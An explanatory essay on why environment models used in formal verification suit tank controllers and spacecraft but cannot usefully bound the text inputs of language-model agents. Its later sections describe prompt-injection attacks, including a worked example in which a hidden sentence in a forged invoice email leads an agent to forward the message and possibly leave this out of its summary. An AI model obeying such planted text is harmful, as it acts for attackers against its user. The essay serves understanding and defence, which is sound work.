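# Why the inputs of language-model agents cannot be modelled in advance, and what that means for verification

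## What an environment model does in a safety proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs in software. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input in a described set, including inputs that nobody thought to try. Engineers describe that set in an environment model, which is an account of everything the surroundings may do to the system. If the model is wrong, the system can fail even if the proof contains no errors.

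Engineers can usually write an adequate environment model for a circuit or a pump controller. This is harder for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads text and chooses actions, such as sending an email, through software tools. The agent's environment consists largely of web pages, documents and messages, some written by people who want the agent to misbehave. Whether anyone can prove such an agent safe before deployment depends on how much the proof must assume about that text.

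### System, environment, property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and the property to check, Φ (the Greek letter phi). A program called a verifier takes all three and returns yes or no. With a no it typically supplies a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. The claim behind a yes has a standard notation:

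S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

In words, S running together with E satisfies Φ. E normally permits many behaviours, and the claim is that none of them, in any order or combination, leads S to break Φ. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) treats the related task of constructing S automatically as a two-player game in which S must win against every sequence of inputs that E can generate. The claim holds whether the inputs come from chance or from a saboteur, as long as E allows them.

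Engineers usually write E by hand, either as constraints on the inputs or as a small abstract machine that stands for the surroundings. The work is slow. Proving how long a program takes to run, for example, requires a model of the processor and memory beneath it, and Seshia reports that building one can take several months even for a relatively simple microcontroller. An environment model is also easy to leave incomplete. Software teams rarely document their environment assumptions in full, according to *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), and many assumptions stay implicit until a check fails because of one.

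### A tank that does and does not overflow

For example, a small controller operates the inlet valve of a tank 100 cm deep. It reads the water level once a second and signals the valve to close at the first reading of 90 cm or more. The valve takes two seconds to close, and water may keep entering at the full rate until it does. Here S is the controller's program, and Φ is the requirement that the level never pass 100 cm. E contains the remaining assumptions, which are that the level starts below 90 cm, the sensor reads correctly, the valve closes when signalled, and the water rises at a rate that may vary in any way but never exceeds 3 cm a second.

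The proof starts from the last reading below 90 cm. By the next reading, one second later, the level has risen by at most 3 cm, so it is below 93 cm. That reading is 90 cm or more, so the controller sends its signal. The water rises at most another 6 cm in the two seconds before the valve shuts, so it stays below 99 cm. If the water rises at most *r* cm a second, the same reasoning gives a peak below 90 + 3*r* cm, so the water stays in the tank for any *r* up to 3⅓.

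If the water can instead rise at up to 4 cm a second, the bound becomes 102 cm and the proof fails. A verifier would then return a run like the one in the last column.

| Time | Event | Level at 3 cm/s | Level at 4 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reading just under 90 cm; valve stays open | 89.9 cm | 89.9 cm |
| 1 s | Reading over 90 cm; controller signals the valve | 92.9 cm | 93.9 cm |
| 2 s | Valve still closing | 95.9 cm | 97.9 cm |
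| 3 s | Valve shut | 98.9 cm | 101.9 cm |

The controller runs the same code in both columns. Only the assumption about the water supply has changed.

*The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) verifies a monitor that keeps the water in a tank between 1 and 12 inches by switching a pump, with a two-second delay before each switch takes effect. Its environment model assumes that the level rises exactly 1 inch a second with the pump on and falls exactly 2 inches a second with it off. The monitor signals at 10 inches on the way up and at 5 on the way down, so the level peaks at 10 + 2 = 12 inches and bottoms out at 5 − 4 = 1 inch. These extremes equal the limits, so a pump that raised the water at 1.1 inches a second would exceed the upper one, reaching 12.2 inches, and the theorem does not cover that pump.

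### What the model leaves out, and what it adds

The model of the 100 cm tank contains no rain, no second hose and no valve that sticks, so in the proof these things do not happen. This is the closed-world assumption, that whatever the environment model leaves out will not occur. The phrase comes from logic, where it means treating any statement not known to be true as false. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for the assumption that training, test and run-time data all come from one probability distribution. The paper also describes the broader idea, under the name "operational design domain". Safety engineers for self-driving vehicles write down this domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is to work, and their safety claims hold only inside it. A Chinese road sign, for example, lies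 outside the domain of a car developed for Europe.

If an omission from E hides a bug, the verifier still returns "yes" and gives no counterexample to inspect, so the bug stays in the product. Seshia lists incorrect environment models among the reasons verification misses bugs.

Engineers guard against errors in an environment model by using an over-approximation, which deliberately allows more behaviour than the real environment can show. If E allows every real behaviour, a proof that holds for all of E also holds for the real environment. Suppose the pump on the 100 cm tank never raises the water by more than 2.5 cm a second. The proof succeeds with an assumed maximum of 3 cm a second, so it also covers the real pump.

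However, an E that allows too much can make the proof fail needlessly. If a cautious engineer writes 4 instead of 3, the verifier reports a spurious counterexample, an overflow that the real pump cannot cause. Someone has to study it and then either narrow E, which takes evidence about the pump, or change the design. Closing the valve at 85 cm would restore the proof, since 85 + 12 = 97, but would sacrifice 5 cm of tank to guard against an event that never happens.

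Microsoft has used this method successfully at scale on Windows device drivers, the software through which the operating system controls hardware. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes a tool that checks whether drivers obey the rules for calling Windows functions, such as the rule that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. A driver cannot run alone, because Windows calls into it and it calls back into Windows, so the SLAM team "closed" each driver with a hand-written environment. This environment consists of a main procedure that may call any of the driver's entry points, and stubs, which are simplified stand-ins for the Windows functions. Where the real function would report success or failure, the stub typically permits either result at any time, even when the real function could not produce it. On the two main families of drivers, 90% and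 98% of the defects that the tool reported were real. The false reports may have come from the stubs or from the simplified copy of the driver that the tool analyses; the published figures do not separate the two.

Drivers suit this treatment because they interact with their environment through a well-defined interface, a known list of functions with known kinds of result. Seshia and colleagues explain the classic successes of verification in general the same way. Even with such an interface, a crude environment model can allow too much behaviour in one respect and too little in another. *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) discusses verifiers that replace a missing function with one that may return anything. The replacement allows results the real function would never give, and it may also miss lasting side effects, such as a change to a file that the program reads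 later. A model that allows every return value can therefore still rest on a closed-world assumption about the disk.

Narrowing E takes judgement about the world as well as mathematics. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small hardware example. A circuit receives requests and cancellations and issues grants. It must eventually grant every request, and it must never issue a grant in the step right after a cancellation or another grant. No circuit can do this if cancellations arrive at every step forever. One could assume that cancellations never arrive, but a circuit built on that assumption would ignore them. It is also enough to make the weaker assumption that each request is followed at some point by a step without a cancellation. Either assumption solves the mathematical problem, but an engineer can tell whether either is true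 only by knowing about the device that sends the cancellations.

An environment model has to be broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough that the system can stay safe under all of it. In *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Jiang (2021) study software that controls physical processes. They find that some existing models are too specific to capture the variety of real surroundings, while others are so abstract that experts in the application cannot interpret the counterexamples. For some systems, there may be no model that meets both requirements. In Seshia and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a broad model would produce so many false error reports that verification would be useless. In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin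 and Tamines (2022) also hold that a faithful and precise model may be impossible to supply where software interacts with people.

### The loop of a language-model agent

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an LLM (large language model) agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a text called the prompt, which includes standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run on the user's computer. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.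 This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the document that introduces the software. The model issues a command to print the file, and the file's contents are added to the prompt. From then on, the model's actions depend on the file's contents as well as the user's request.

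For a language-model agent, S is the harness together with the model and its tools, and Φ might be that the agent never sends a private file to an outside address. The decisive part of E for the tank was one number, 3 cm a second, but for the agent E would have to describe whatever a tool call can return, including the possible contents of a README file, a web page or an inbox.

Such a description can go wrong in two ways. The first is prompt injection, an attack in which content the agent reads causes it to act for the attacker instead of the user, for example by uploading the user's passwords. The attack can arrive in untrusted content, which is text the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote and that may come from an attacker, such as a README file in a stranger's project. The second is distribution shift, which can occur without an attacker. It is a difference between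 the inputs in a system's training or tests and those it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night.

### Tests, distributional guarantees and universal guarantees

Evidence that a system is safe varies in strength. Suppose an engineer fills the tank 1,000 times on a test rig and it never overflows. Taken alone, this result shows only that the tank did not overflow during those 1,000 fillings, which may all have taken place at low water pressure.

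A distributional guarantee goes further by bounding how often failure occurs when inputs come from a stated probability distribution. If the 1,000 fillings were independent samples from the same distribution as the fillings in service, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. (At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%.) The bound permits rare failures, and it no longer applies when the distribution changes, as it would with a new pump. It also no longer applies if someone looks for the filling pattern that causes an overflow and repeats it, because that person's choices are not samples from the old distribution.

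A universal guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input or action in a stated set. For example, the tank proof covers every pattern of inflow up to 3 cm a second, common or rare, accidental or malicious. The SLAM team made the same distinction when they set out to build a verifier that covers all possible behaviours of a driver, where a testing tool covers only a subset. The guarantee applies only to the stated set, so at 4 cm a second the tank proof guarantees nothing, not even a low failure rate.

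Testing an agent on 500 web pages gives evidence of the first kind. A bound on its failure rate over the pages its users typically visit would be distributional. A universal guarantee has to specify the set of inputs it covers, but that set can be broad. For example, if an agent's harness has no means of sending email, directly or through another tool, the agent will send none, whatever text it reads.

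## Verifying spacecraft software against an indifferent world

Flight software reads sensors and sends commands to valves, motors and switches. Its environment is everything outside the program, including much of the spacecraft. A jammed thruster affects the program much as a gust of wind does, because in both cases a command does not have its usual effect. Engineers can measure most of this environment, or at least list the ways it can go wrong.

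### The model behind a Mars landing

NASA's InSight lander reached Mars on 26 November 2018. Radio signals from Earth take minutes to reach Mars, so the software had to control the entry, descent and landing on its own. *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Pre-Flight Performance Predictions* (Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues) describes the simulation that engineers used to predict the outcome. The simulation ran the flight software itself, and a model of the environment supplied everything else.

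| Part of the model | Contents | What varied from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Equations for the lander's position and rotation under Martian gravity | Position, speed and orientation at the start |
| Atmosphere | Air density and winds for four levels of dust | Density and winds |
| Ground | Elevation map and terrain types, from photographs taken in orbit | The place where the lander came down |
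| Spacecraft | Aerodynamics, parachute, engines, mass | All of these, including the direction and strength of each thruster |
| Sensors | Navigation sensors and landing radar | Misalignment and constant errors in the readings |

InSight had the same outer shape as Phoenix, an earlier Mars lander, so the engineers started from the Phoenix simulation and kept its aerodynamic data. But they needed a new atmosphere model because InSight was the first mission to land during the Martian dust storm season. The new model covered conditions from ordinary background dust to a global storm.

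A Monte Carlo analysis runs a simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The InSight engineers typically simulated 8,001 landings per analysis, then compared the results with a list of requirements. For example, peak deceleration had to stay below 13 times Earth's gravity in 99% of the runs, and 99% of the landing points had to fall within an ellipse of 150 km by 35 km. In an analysis after launch, the estimated probability of a safe landing was about 99% under each of the four dust conditions.

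That figure is distributional, and the distributions were the engineers' own estimates of how much the air, the parachute and the sensors might vary.

On the day, the lander behaved differently than in any of the runs. Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues compare the predictions with the lander's recorded data in *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment*. An hour before entry, the predicted landing area was an ellipse about 77 km long and 23 km wide. InSight landed inside it, but more than 10 km from the centre. It touched down about 35 seconds earlier than predicted, near the edge of the expected range. Its peak deceleration was just over 8 g, slightly above the predicted maximum but far below the 13 g limit.

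A slow roll probably caused the miss. The lander began to turn clockwise as the air pressure on it built up, then reversed direction just after the pressure peaked. No simulation had shown this reversal. While the lander was tilted, its lift pushed it north. When the engineers reran the final prediction with the recorded rotation entered by hand, the centre of the ellipse moved to within about 3 km of the true landing site.

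Investigators could not establish why the InSight lander rolled. If its aerodynamics were as designed, the air above 10 km was thinner than the model assumed. But InSight carried no instruments to measure the air during entry, so an error in the model's aerodynamics could be mistaken for an error in its atmosphere, or the reverse. In *Assessment of InSight Landing Site Predictions*, Golombek, Kass and colleagues (2020) judged that the forecasts of temperature and pressure during the descent, and of a safe landing surface, were correct.

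InSight therefore landed safely with an environment model that was wrong in at least one respect. The requirements left a wide margin, and the unmodelled roll used only part of it.

### Simulated faults for a lunar orbiter

LADEE, a NASA probe launched in September 2013 to study the thin atmosphere and dust around the Moon, had a small budget and a planned mission of only 100 days. *Validation and Verification of LADEE Models and Software*, which Gundy-Burlet wrote before the launch, describes how her team built a model of the control software's environment alongside the software itself. Engineers drew both the software and the spacecraft as diagrams in Simulink, a modelling tool. Once the software worked against the simulated spacecraft, another tool turned the software's diagrams into C code.

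The engineers could make the simulated spacecraft's power, heating and propulsion systems fail on command. They set up faults ranging from excessive temperatures to stuck thrusters, then checked whether the software responded correctly within the time allowed. Gundy-Burlet considered the model detailed enough for developing and testing the software, but not authoritative about how the real vehicle would behave.

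Tests therefore moved in stages towards real equipment. The team first ran the diagrams on a workstation, then ran the generated code on a processor like the one in the probe, and finally on engineering copies of the flight electronics. Team members also took one of these copies to the sites where other groups were building instruments and connected it to them. Where they skipped this visit, critical defects were discovered only during assembly of the spacecraft.

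The team wrote many requirements in a precise form that a program could check, such as a limit on the pointing error in a given flight mode. Gundy-Burlet calls it intractable to analyze every possible run of the complete flight software, so her team checked the requirements against data recorded during tests. In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, the property Φ was formal, but the evidence covered only the runs that took place.

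### The Remote Agent Experiment

In 1997, part of another NASA program, Remote Agent, underwent a more exhaustive kind of check. Two years later, Remote Agent became the first artificial intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft, the probe Deep Space 1. It received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and worked out the commands itself. It consisted of a planner, which turned goals into a schedule, an executive, which carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone, which worked out from sensor readings what had broken.

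*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) prints the list of possible hardware faults that Livingstone needed. For example, each of 12 switches could be stuck on or stuck off, and each of eight thruster valves could be stuck closed. A current sensor could enter an "unknown" state in which it might report any value, which over-approximates the ways a sensor can fail. The three power buses, which distribute electricity, had no failed state. The designers made this closed-world assumption openly, explaining that they considered a bus failure too fatal and too unlikely to include.

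#### Scenario tests

The developers tested Remote Agent by varying the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses in a planned flight scenario. They ran more than 300 tests on simple simulators and repeated them for each of six software releases. Realistic test equipment was scarce and could not run faster than real time, so they managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of these systems. Between April 1997 and April 1999, the project collected 580 problem reports, most of them about bugs.

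Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* why this kind of testing covers so little of an autonomous program. The program must respond to any combination of events, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. It also runs several tasks at once, and the order in which they take turns can vary, so a program that passes a test can still fail when it receives the same inputs again.

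#### Five errors before the flight

In April and May 1997, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, to check the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with one another. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. For example, a task that needs the camera on first locks that condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background task sleeps until something changes, then checks that every locked condition still holds.

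The team reduced about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model in about 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about a week, and each run typically lasted between half a second and 20 seconds. The runs revealed five errors. Four were serious faults in how tasks took turns, and the fifth was only an inefficiency that made some code run twice. According to the developers, testing would probably have missed these errors.

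One of the errors could leave a broken condition unnoticed:

1. The background task compares the number of recorded events with the number at its last check, and finds nothing new.
2. Before it goes to sleep, a locked condition fails and the number of events goes up.
3. The background task goes to sleep anyway, since it has already made its comparison.
4. It has missed the signal that should have woken it, so the tasks that rely on the broken condition carry on.

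This discovery needed only a very small model of the outside world, in which a condition could fail at any moment, including between steps 1 and 3. The checker tried every order of events. The team proposed putting the comparison and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

#### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the operators noticed that it had not switched off the probe's ion engine as planned. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the developers' account by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, attributes this to a deadlock in the executive. Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, so neither could continue. The probe was healthy, and the operators stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

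By late that afternoon the developers had found the cause, a missing critical section. One task had checked for new events, a signal had arrived just after the check, and the task had gone to sleep. The same two tasks could have deadlocked in thousands of runs on the ground, but never had. The developers wrote a fix, but the mission managers declined to send it to the probe because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a short run. On the Friday, a new six-hour scenario achieved the remaining objectives with the faulty code still on board.

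#### The weekend analysis

Meanwhile, the Ames team wanted to know whether its methods could have found the error. That Friday afternoon, some members began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these to colleagues without saying where they thought the fault lay. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java, and the checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

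This error had the same structure as the background-task error from 1997. The earlier analysis missed it because the programmers wrote the faulty section after that analysis had ended. The 1997 team was also evaluating a method, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive.

The 1997 discovery is better evidence than the weekend result that a model checker can find a deadlock nobody suspects. That weekend, the team already knew that a failure had happened and that it involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. They showed that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected deadlock.

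A report of no errors is harder to interpret because, as Pecheur points out, it depends on the model matching the real design. Havelund and colleagues had simplified the program informally, without proving that their simplifications preserved every error. In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues name size as the method's main limitation, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components that run in parallel. They report promising results for early designs, which describe a satellite only by its operating modes. Even for these designs, the engineers make closed-world assumptions. They can forbid a combination of modes, and the checker then leaves it out, on the assumption that some mechanism or procedure will prevent it in the finished satellite.

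### When the surroundings differ from the model

The deadlock was a software error. Nothing unusual happened in space, and a correct program would have handled the same timing. Errors in the environment model also affected the experiment.

One such error was the assumption in the planner's tests that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take over an hour. In early 1999, the developers discovered that the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a schedule, partly because of these longer turns. They redesigned the scenario and wrote 88 new tests around the moments at which the plan's structure would change. These tests suggested that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the developers prepared a procedure for such a failure.

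Two more mismatches appeared in flight. The planner's first search differed from the rehearsal on the ground because the probe and the test computer held different lists of asteroids, but the planner still produced a correct plan. In the second run, a message about the state of the ion engine never reached Remote Agent. The developers knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had ruled the problem out of scope. Its record of the engine's state was wrong from then on, but this did no harm. A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off, which gave the managers some protection against worse surprises.

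A similar error probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost contact with as it arrived at Mars in December 1999. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded the following March that the descent engines had most probably shut down too early. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect touchdown, but tests had shown that they could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m above the ground. The software could store this signal and shut down the engines at about 40 m, when it began checking for touchdown. The requirements given to the programmers did not describe the false signal, and the programmers did not allow for it. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm the explanation.

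This cause could be classed as either kind of error. The written description omitted a known behavior of the hardware, but a program that discarded old signals before checking for touchdown would have been safe despite the omission.

The loss of the Hakuto-R lander in April 2023 is a clearer case of a faulty environment model. Its operator, the Japanese company ispace, published its findings a month later. On the way to its landing site on the Moon, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and its measured altitude jumped. A software filter meant to protect against a broken altitude sensor rejected the correct readings from then on. The lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

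The company completed the critical design review, a major check of the design, in early 2021 and later changed the landing site. It had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The designers had allowed for a broken sensor but not for the cliff, so the software treated the cliff as a sensor fault.

Physical environment models are therefore incomplete too, and the gaps can cause a mission to fail. Such a failure need not be bad luck, since any lander with the same filter on the same route would probably have failed. But nothing in nature searches for these gaps, as an adversary would. The crater rim was not placed there to exploit the filter, and it will not move once engineers add it to their maps.

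Mars does not change in response to a better model, so a correction to the model stays useful for later missions. The simulation for the Perseverance rover's landing in 2021 built on those for Phoenix, InSight and other missions. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) compares its predictions with flight data to identify which parts of the model need more work. The next mission may land in a different season or use a different vehicle, as InSight did after Phoenix, but engineers know about such changes in advance and can adjust the model for them.

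### Attackers against spacecraft

People can also attack spacecraft. Someone who breaks into the radio link can send false commands, and satellite security has traditionally concentrated on that link. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because satellite builders increasingly buy sensors and other components from outside companies and often cannot inspect the software inside them.

McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026) study what happens when one of these components is malicious in *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*. They simulated a satellite that ran NASA's core Flight System, a software framework from the same family that LADEE used. The satellite had three star trackers, which are cameras that work out its orientation from the positions of stars. The attacker controlled one of the trackers, which had access to the true readings.

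The satellite had two standard defences against faulty sensors. It combined the readings of all three star trackers, so that errors in one would have less effect. A program called a limit checker also switched off any tracker if the change between its successive readings was too large or too small several times in a row. The researchers first tuned these limits so that genuine readings would pass.

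The malicious tracker then repeatedly changed its reading by an amount halfway between the two limits. Each change looked acceptable, but the reported orientation was false. The satellite did not reach its target orientation in any of the tests, even though only one of the three trackers was malicious. The total pointing error over each manoeuvre was about 5 in normal operation, and at least 74 under this attack with all three trackers in use.

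Random faults rarely produce a long series of wrong readings that all stay within the limits, but an attacker who knows the limits can produce one deliberately. Tightening the limits leads to the dilemma in the paper's title, because at some stricter settings the limit checker switched off uncompromised trackers and the manoeuvre failed with no attacker present.

In another attack, the tracker sent correct readings at the wrong times, holding one back and then sending two together. The limit checker had to tolerate this pattern because an honest tracker might occasionally produce it. With two honest trackers alongside it, the damage was much smaller, but the manoeuvre still took about 3.4% longer, which the researchers say could be catastrophic in some missions.

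These experiments used simulated hardware and basic defences. McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the three trackers would have exposed the false readings in their main attack. This check works only if at most one tracker is malicious, and they doubt that more fixed rules would stop an attacker who can adapt to each one. Their results are strong evidence against relying on the two defences they tested, but weaker evidence about satellites in general.

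In these attacks, someone who wanted the satellite to fail supplied the misleading star tracker readings, whereas Hakuto-R's misleading altitude readings came from the shape of the Moon. Both reached flight software through a sensor. A spacecraft can therefore face an adversary, while a machine on Earth, such as a water tank controller, may face only physical processes.

A malicious star tracker is limited in what it can send. Each reading consists of four numbers, and a range check rejects any number outside the range −1 to 1. An engineer can therefore cover every false reading that passes the check with a one-sentence environment model, in which one tracker may send any four numbers in that range at any time. The simulated satellite failed against a small part of what this model allows, so a proof would require a better design.

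## Why text inputs resist a useful bound

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half of English) is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

A computer that had tested a billion 1,000-token texts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷. Most possible texts of that length are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish would still leave too many to test. If a writer had only two sensible choices for each token, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible texts, or about 10³⁰¹.

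A proof can still cover a huge set of inputs if the set has a simple structure. The tank proof covered infinitely many patterns of inflow with one number. If a star tracker stores each of its four numbers in 64 bits, a series of 66 readings has about as many possible values as a text of 1,000 tokens, but one sentence can describe every possible series of readings.

A harness accepts texts only up to some length, so the set of possible inputs is finite. An engineer can bound it in a few seconds as any text up to that length. This bound is a valid over-approximation, because it includes every email and web page that the agent will ever read, but proving anything useful from it is difficult.

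### Too narrow or too broad

Suppose an agent handles a bookkeeper's email, and Φ is the requirement that it forward an invoice only when the bookkeeper would want it forwarded. An engineer might put into E the email the bookkeeper usually gets from known suppliers, which is invoices, reminders and queries sent in good faith. If a new supplier writes in Polish, or a fraudster copies an old invoice and changes the account number, that email is not in E, and a proof that relies on E does not cover it. The harness cannot check whether each email is in E as it arrives, because good faith is not a feature of the text.

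The engineer could add new suppliers, other languages and known frauds to the list, but it would still omit whatever nobody thought of. Agents meet situations that their designers did not anticipate, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this open-endedness among the features that distinguish agents from conventional machine-learning systems.

At the other extreme, E allows any text. Some guarantees still hold, such as that an agent with no means of sending email will not send any. But the bookkeeper's agent has to forward some invoices and leave others alone, and the model makes that choice. To prove Φ, the engineer would have to show that the model chooses correctly for every possible text. Current models do not. Testers keep finding texts that make a model act against its user, at rates that depend on how many attempts they get. Even if no text could make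 a future model do this, engineers have no established way to prove that about a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

With the tank, an engineer could dismiss a spurious counterexample by showing that the pump cannot deliver 4 cm a second. An inbox open to the public has no comparable limit. A verifier might return a counterexample made of odd symbols that no supplier would write, but the engineer could not dismiss it, because any stranger can email those symbols. Assuming that such an inbox can receive any text at all is therefore hardly an over-approximation.

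Engineers usually resolve this kind of dilemma by finding some regularity in the inputs. Text differs from physical inputs in three ways that make such regularity hard to find.

### One letter can reverse the right action

In the tank, a slightly faster inflow raises the peak slightly, and a slower inflow never produces a higher peak. An engineer who finds the fastest inflow safe therefore knows that every slower one is safe too.

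Text has no extremes of this kind. "The payment is now due" and "The payment is not due" differ by one letter and call for opposite actions. Changing one digit of an account number can send the money to someone else. By contrast, a one-line reminder in English and a two-page letter in Portuguese may call for the same payment. If an agent handles one text correctly, that implies little about how it will handle similar texts, and there is no worst email whose safe handling would show that the agent handles all others safely.

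Physical systems can have sudden jumps as well. The software filter on the Hakuto-R lander rejected altitude readings beyond a threshold. But designers choose such a rule and can look it up in the program. A language model's decision whether to forward an invoice comes from training, and nobody has a list of the wordings that change it.

### Content can act as an instruction

Text that an agent reads can act as instructions, whereas a sensor reading cannot rewrite the tank controller's program. An agent's prompt mixes instructions with the contents of emails and web pages, and the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, who identified this as the root of prompt injection. Fogel said that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege within the sequence.

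Developers can put markers around untrusted content and train the model to give that content less weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the content, and their effect depends on the training. According to Syed and colleagues, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

Database programmers had met a similar problem much earlier, called SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of the database language SQL into a form, such as a login page, and the database executes it. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, followed instructions in text that it was supposed to translate. Willison named this attack "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.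 The same defence isn't available for ordinary language models, because they have no separate channel for data.

In these early examples, the attacker typed the text into the application. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the attack to content that an application retrieves, such as a web page, and demonstrated it against several deployed applications. The attacker then doesn't need access to the application and only has to leave text where the application will retrieve it. Most researchers call this version indirect prompt injection, but *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, from the email-security company Sublime Security, uses "direct" for attempts to make an agent act and "indirect" for attempts to mislead an AI system that screens email.

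An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in content. A user who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the steps in the README file. When researchers at Google searched the public web for prompt injections, some came from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with a request that AI agents not follow the malicious commands it describes.

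In a small experiment reported in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a worked answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see, including a sixth problem, a request that the solver identify itself and a request for a cryptographic signature. Both assistants ignored the two requests and solved the sixth problem. Neither added a problem when given the version without hidden text.

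Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the experiment does not establish a failure rate. It does show that text can add to an agent's task without any obvious attack. The two assistants resisted the additions that looked like commands, but the extra problem looked like part of the quiz.

### Authors respond to how agents behave

Water enters the tank in the same way whatever program the controller runs, but people who write text for agents can study the agents first. For example, one group of fraudulent websites asks agents for payments of a few dollars. Amit Banker of the security company Zscaler suspects that the sites' creators chose small sums to stay within agents' typical spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

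Attackers also adapt to email filters. Microsoft (2026) describes a large phishing campaign whose senders used invisible characters to keep filters from recognising telltale words. Research on prompt injection had made the same characters popular as a way to hide instructions for AI models.

Attackers adapt their texts to the agent, which undermines a distributional guarantee because the distribution of inputs then depends on the agent. When developers add a filter or a spending limit, they also change what attackers write. In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, a change to the agent S alters the real environment that the model E is supposed to describe. If an engineer builds E from last year's attacks, the model describes texts that people wrote for last year's agents.

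### One email, from inbox to tool call

Suppose a fraudster emails the bookkeeper a forged invoice. The fraudster also hides a sentence in the email, in white letters one pixel high, asking AI agents to forward the message to a certain address.

1. The email arrives. The bookkeeper's mail program shows the invoice and no sign of the extra sentence.
2. The bookkeeper asks the agent to sort the morning's messages. The harness adds this request to the prompt, and the model returns a tool call to read the inbox.
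3. The mail tool extracts the text of each message, whatever its size or colour. The harness appends all of it to the prompt, including the hidden sentence.
4. The model continues from a sequence that contains both the bookkeeper's request and the fraudster's. If it treats the hidden sentence as part of the job, it returns a call to the forwarding tool.
5. The harness finds that the call has the right format and that the agent has permission to forward mail, so it executes the call.
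6. The tool reports success, and the model goes on to the next message. Its final summary may not mention the forwarding.

The mail tool and the harness worked as designed. The outcome depended on step 4, where models differ and the same model may respond differently to another wording. Nothing equivalent can happen in the tank, because water cannot carry a request to leave the valve open.

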